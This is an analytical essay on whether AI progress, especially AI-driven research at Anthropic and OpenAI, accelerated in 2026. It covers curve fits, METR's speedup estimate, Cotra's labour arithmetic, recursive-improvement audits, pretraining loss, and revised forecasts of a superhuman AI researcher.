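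The average could also fall because of a. In the first version, the figures fit equally well if b = 1 and a = 0, which would mean that ideas aren't getting harder to find and the additional researchers are only repeating each other's work. This ambiguity exists even if the scores are perfect. In real data, longer reference lists and missing records can also lower the average without any change in a or b.

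## What the 2026 measurements of acceleration show

Forecasters can test which shape of growth curve has predicted best so far, even though early data can't identify the true shape. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reports this test for four measures of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR's time horizon is how long a human would take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI built the other two measures, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning tasks.

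It then fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is capability and t is time:

| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line that bends at a date chosen from the data |
| Line with a logarithmic term | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
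| Exponential | y = a + b e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

Epoch AI tested which curve forecast best by withholding the later data. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024, measured its error in predicting the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the test.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The reasoning split predicted best across those three. Reasoning models started ahead of other models and then improved two to three times as fast. But several of the accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the exact form of the growth remains unclear.

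The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in June 2024 wouldn't have known to draw a second line. Its success still matters for the question of ideas, because we'd expect two straight lines if one advance, reinforcement learning for reasoning, had raised the pace once. But Epoch AI notes that companies began using more compute to run their models at about the same time, so the break has more than one possible cause.

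WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not been training their models for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

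The scale used to measure progress can distort the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range before reasoning models arrived, so correcting for this would probably make the later acceleration look larger. In another period, the same flaw could show an acceleration where there was none.

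### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

The reasoning break dates from 2024. Anthropic's data raised the question of whether a second break had followed, this time caused by AI doing research. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version expressed more doubt about that limit. METR, which read the confidential version, calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its main indicators.

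Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. In its report of November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

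The public evidence for this is mostly one graph of Anthropic's version of the ECI, known as AECI, which includes unreleased models. Different ways of reading the data give quite different speedups:

| Analysis | Speedup |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| METR, other choices of method | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4× |
| dprkay, with a one-time jump allowed | 1.63× |
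| dprkay, with the faster trend starting ten weeks after the jump | 1.69× |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4×. The scores of Anthropic's older models may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

The last two rows come from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread, and deal with a different problem. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a family of models above Opus, previously its largest. A single jump of that kind can look like a faster trend. Suppose a company's models gain a steady 15 points a year, plus a one-time jump of 6 points halfway through one year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year has a slope of 24 points a year, so progress appears 1.6 times as fast although the steady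 rate never changed.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models could validly be read as showing a single jump, but that this reading fails once the internal models are added. Adding them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7×, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9×. dprkay's fits also indicate that something besides a jump happened, but the change in trend is smaller when the fits allow for the jump. The fits also depend on only a few models with wide error bars.

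The cause is much harder to establish than the speedup. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident the explanation isn't faster growth in training compute. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so outsiders can't check them. dprkay points out that two of the eleven researchers quoted in the public version mentioned hiring, and that one of them favoured a non-AI explanation that is redacted.

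The comparison with OpenAI is the best public reason to doubt that AI agents caused Anthropic's acceleration. nostalgebraist, who suspects that reinforcement learning caused both companies' accelerations, observes that each company's ECI slope roughly doubled only once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's 2024 acceleration to AI agents, which weren't good enough then. If Anthropic's compute and hiring trends stay the same, another year of data could show whether its slope keeps rising or stays at its new level, as the reinforcement learning explanation predicts.

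### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues that if METR is right and AI is the cause, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her estimate of about a factor of ten depends on three steps.

Her argument begins with effective compute. If it grows twice as fast while training compute keeps to its old trend, algorithmic efficiency has to supply all of the extra growth. When algorithms account for a share s of normal growth, measured in logarithms, their pace must rise by a factor of:

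1 + 1/s

The factor is 3 if algorithms supply half of normal growth and 2.5 if they supply two-thirds. Cotra puts it at roughly 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Older efficiency estimates would justify a higher factor. Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency grew 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, algorithms supplied only 34% of growth, and the factor would be 3.9.

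Next, Cotra allows for the compute that experiments need. If labour and compute have equal weights and compute growth doesn't speed up, labour has to rise by the square of the required factor, which gives a factor of 4 to 9. With Tadepalli's slightly higher weight for labour, the range is about 3.5 to 7.4. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, labour has to rise by the cube, or 8 to 27. If labour and compute are strong complements, even unlimited labour may not be enough.

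Finally, faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's research staff normally grows 2.4-fold a year and its research compute fourfold, which is just enough to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. If the company doubles that rate for four months, it gets through eight months of improvements, four more than usual. In four normal months, the product of its staff and compute would have grown by a factor of (2.4 × 4)^(1/3), or about 2.1. AI has to make up for that missing growth, so the labour required rises from 4 times the normal amount to about 8.5.

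Cotra's rough answer of 10 is close to that result of 9. But if the company had tripled its rate, the same calculation would put the requirement at about 41. The third step magnifies any error in the first two, so the tenfold figure is better read as "several times, perhaps dozens".

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12×, which is surprisingly close to her estimate. But staff surveys are poorly calibrated, and her range is wide enough that many other answers would also have matched it. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Under several standard economic models, and assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, this implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Kwa says that others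 at METR disagree. Even if this lower limit is right, a doubling is far below a tenfold increase.

A more basic problem with Cotra's argument is that it infers the amount of added labour from how much progress sped up, so it overestimates that labour if anything else contributed to the speedup. For example, if somebody at Anthropic had an idea in 2025 that doubled the value of every later experiment, algorithms would improve twice as fast with no extra labour.

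### Testing whether improvement compounds

The most alarming extrapolation, which Cotra calls naive, is that each improvement in AI speeds up the next and superintelligence arrives within a year. Published research offers little direct evidence on this. As of October 2026, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) covered 114 studies of AI systems that improve AI systems. Ninety of those studies described their own system as recursively self-improving.

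Most of those 90 showed that the final system was better than the first. Only 60% tested it on tasks that weren't used to choose the improvements. Only 22% ran the whole process at least two more times and checked the results, which helps distinguish a reliable method from a lucky run.

Recursive improvement requires a better procedure for finding improvements, as well as a better product. The right check is what Chen and colleagues call a swap test, in which researchers give an earlier and a later version of the procedure the same starting system and budget, then compare the results. If the earlier version raises the system's score from 50 to 58 and the later one raises it from 50 to 62, the procedure has improved by 4 points. To show that the improvement compounds, researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations and find that the gap grows.

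Twenty-six of the studies claimed to have a better procedure. Only four ran a comparison with identical starting points and matched budgets.

These are mostly small academic systems, so the audit doesn't refute METR's conclusion about a company with thousands of processors. But the same distinction applies to Anthropic. A steeper AECI curve shows that the models are improving faster, not that Claude has become a better researcher. Anthropic could run a swap test by giving two similar teams the same code, base model and computing budget, with one team using a 2025 Claude model and the other the latest one. After a few months, it could compare the efficiency gains each team had found. The experiment would be expensive, and the faster team's discoveries would have to be kept from the other, but it would provide far stronger evidence than a trend line.

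### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On November 22, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5. The company measured all of them on the same text, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two connected lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterwards.

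If the loss is in natural logarithms, a fall of 0.156 raises the typical probability a model assigns to the correct next token by about 17%, and a fall of 0.022 raises it by about 2%. The sevenfold change in slope is therefore a shift from very slow to fairly quick improvement, and the ratio would be smaller if the earlier period had been less flat.

gw attributes the flatness of the early line to a backlog of research that reached one model at the same moment. This explanation rests partly on public remarks by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition. gw adds that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either slope. Together, the two lines fall by about 0.19 in the four years from late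 2022, or roughly 0.05 a year, which is about twice the early rate and a third of the recent one.

Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, released in 2026, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, which supports this reading. Part of the recent fall in loss therefore only brought OpenAI's main models to a level the company had already reached by using more compute. The later drop to GPT-6.2 went well below that level.

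The measurement could also be flawed. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but acknowledges that OpenAI used only a small amount of text. Code from one company is also a narrow sample. If AI models wrote some of it, later models trained on similar AI-written code might predict it better without improving at anything else. OpenAI could check this by publishing the loss on several kinds of text, including some written before language models existed.

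The biggest puzzle is that loss broke from its trend while public measures of capability, including the ECI and METR's own capability index, did not. METR proposed an explanation in a short research note on December 5, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Models differ in how much they benefit from producing more output, such as longer reasoning, and this might explain the mismatch. For example, scores could have kept rising through 2025 because models were learning to use longer reasoning, then kept the same pace in 2026 because better pretraining took over. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis and has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

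Kaplan's figures for the Claude Sonnet models showed that capability can rise while pretraining loss barely changes. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated the size of this effect for open reasoning models. Among models with the same loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). About half of the progress in these models therefore didn't depend on lower loss. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading companies' models.

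### Five explanations for the acceleration

Neither Anthropic's AECI scores nor OpenAI's loss data identify new ideas directly. An increase in the supply of ideas is one of at least five possible causes of the measured acceleration.

| Explanation | Evidence in its favour | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | gw thinks OpenAI had spare capacity to draw on | Training the old recipe with the new budget |
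| Better data | In Patel and Han's small models, data brought larger gains than model changes | Training the 2025 design on 2026 data, and the reverse |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in mathematics and programming | Scores on tasks that nobody can check automatically |
| Faster refinement | Anthropic merges eight times as much code per day | A record of every adopted change and the compute it saved |
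| New ideas | Large gains with no other known source would fit | The same record, with experts judging which changes were new |

Of the first three explanations, only better data could account for the results at both companies. METR rules out faster growth in compute at Anthropic, although compute may have mattered at OpenAI. Reinforcement learning could explain Anthropic's scores, but OpenAI measured its loss before that stage of training. Better data is especially hard to rule out because companies reveal little about what they train on.

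*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizon estimates on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives some of the results. METR had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that test judgement. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models that are excellent at coding but poor at deciding what is worth testing would speed up the refinement of existing ideas much more than the supply of new ones.

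On present evidence, the acceleration seems most likely to come from faster refinement together with the delayed benefits of a few older ideas. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was a real conceptual advance, but it came before both breaks that people now discuss. Older ideas whose efficiency gains grow with scale could also be producing larger benefits now.

A record of adopted changes would test this explanation if it showed when someone first proposed each change, when a small experiment first showed it worked, and when the company first used it in a leading model. A doubling in the number of new proposals since 2025 would be evidence of faster conceptual progress. If only the delay between proposal and use had shrunk, the company would be working through its existing ideas faster, and the effect would fade as the backlog ran out. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably already have most of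 this information.

### A new construction in mathematics

New ideas from AI could cause the next acceleration even if they didn't cause the one in early 2026. The strongest evidence that AI can produce such ideas comes from outside AI research. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

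The conjecture concerns problems that are too hard to solve exactly, so people settle for approximate answers. One such problem is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An efficient method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible result. If the conjecture is true, no efficient method can guarantee more unless P = NP, and similar limits apply to many other problems.

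Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years and knew what people had already tried, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. The earlier measures of novelty lack this kind of expert judgement. The proof, which has been verified in Lean, is hard to reconcile with the view that AI can only refine people's existing ideas.

It applies only partly to AI research. A proof checker definitively accepts or rejects a proof, and an AI system can make many attempts until one passes. Training experiments cost more, their results are noisy, and they can be misleading if the idea works differently at a larger scale. People had also posed the conjecture two decades earlier, so the AI system didn't have to decide which question was worth asking.

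Some AI research looks more like mathematics, though. "Find a training method that reaches this loss with half the compute" is a precise goal that can be scored automatically, and a new construction could meet it just as a new construction settled the conjecture. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. That seems plausible for ideas whose benefits show up in small experiments. For an idea like the Transformer, whose advantage grew with scale, the supply of compute would still limit how quickly anyone could recognize it.

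### What forecasters concluded

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts more than almost anyone. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecast timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

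After METR's report appeared, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used its numbers to estimate that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, measured in logarithms, its contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. In August, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. They now also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

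The February figure (65% of the scenario's pace) and the November figure (five months ahead of the scenario) measure different things, so the change between them does not by itself show a sudden leap in AI progress. The February grade compared benchmark scores and similar quantities with the scenario's predictions. The November comparison used an estimate of how much AI speeds up research, and that estimate is uncertain and partly based on redacted evidence. If AI's share of the acceleration turned out to be 30% instead of 80%, the speedup from AI would be only 1.2, and most of the reason for the new dates would disappear.

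METR's result still surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15× to 1.3× in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who greatly revised their view had previously misjudged the trend. Revising one's view is reasonable, but how much to revise it depends on how much one trusts conclusions whose supporting evidence is secret.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence sooner, particularly because of AI's success in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers his change of mind and several similar ones, along with the views of many sceptics.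 Patel's argument holds only if the success in mathematics carries over to AI research, where experiments are slow and expensive.

Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel hosted on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. A forecaster can accept METR's twofold speedup and still agree with Erdil, because a faster pace doesn't have to keep accelerating. The pace could level off when the remaining work depends on experiments that need more compute, or on choices of research direction that AI still makes badly.
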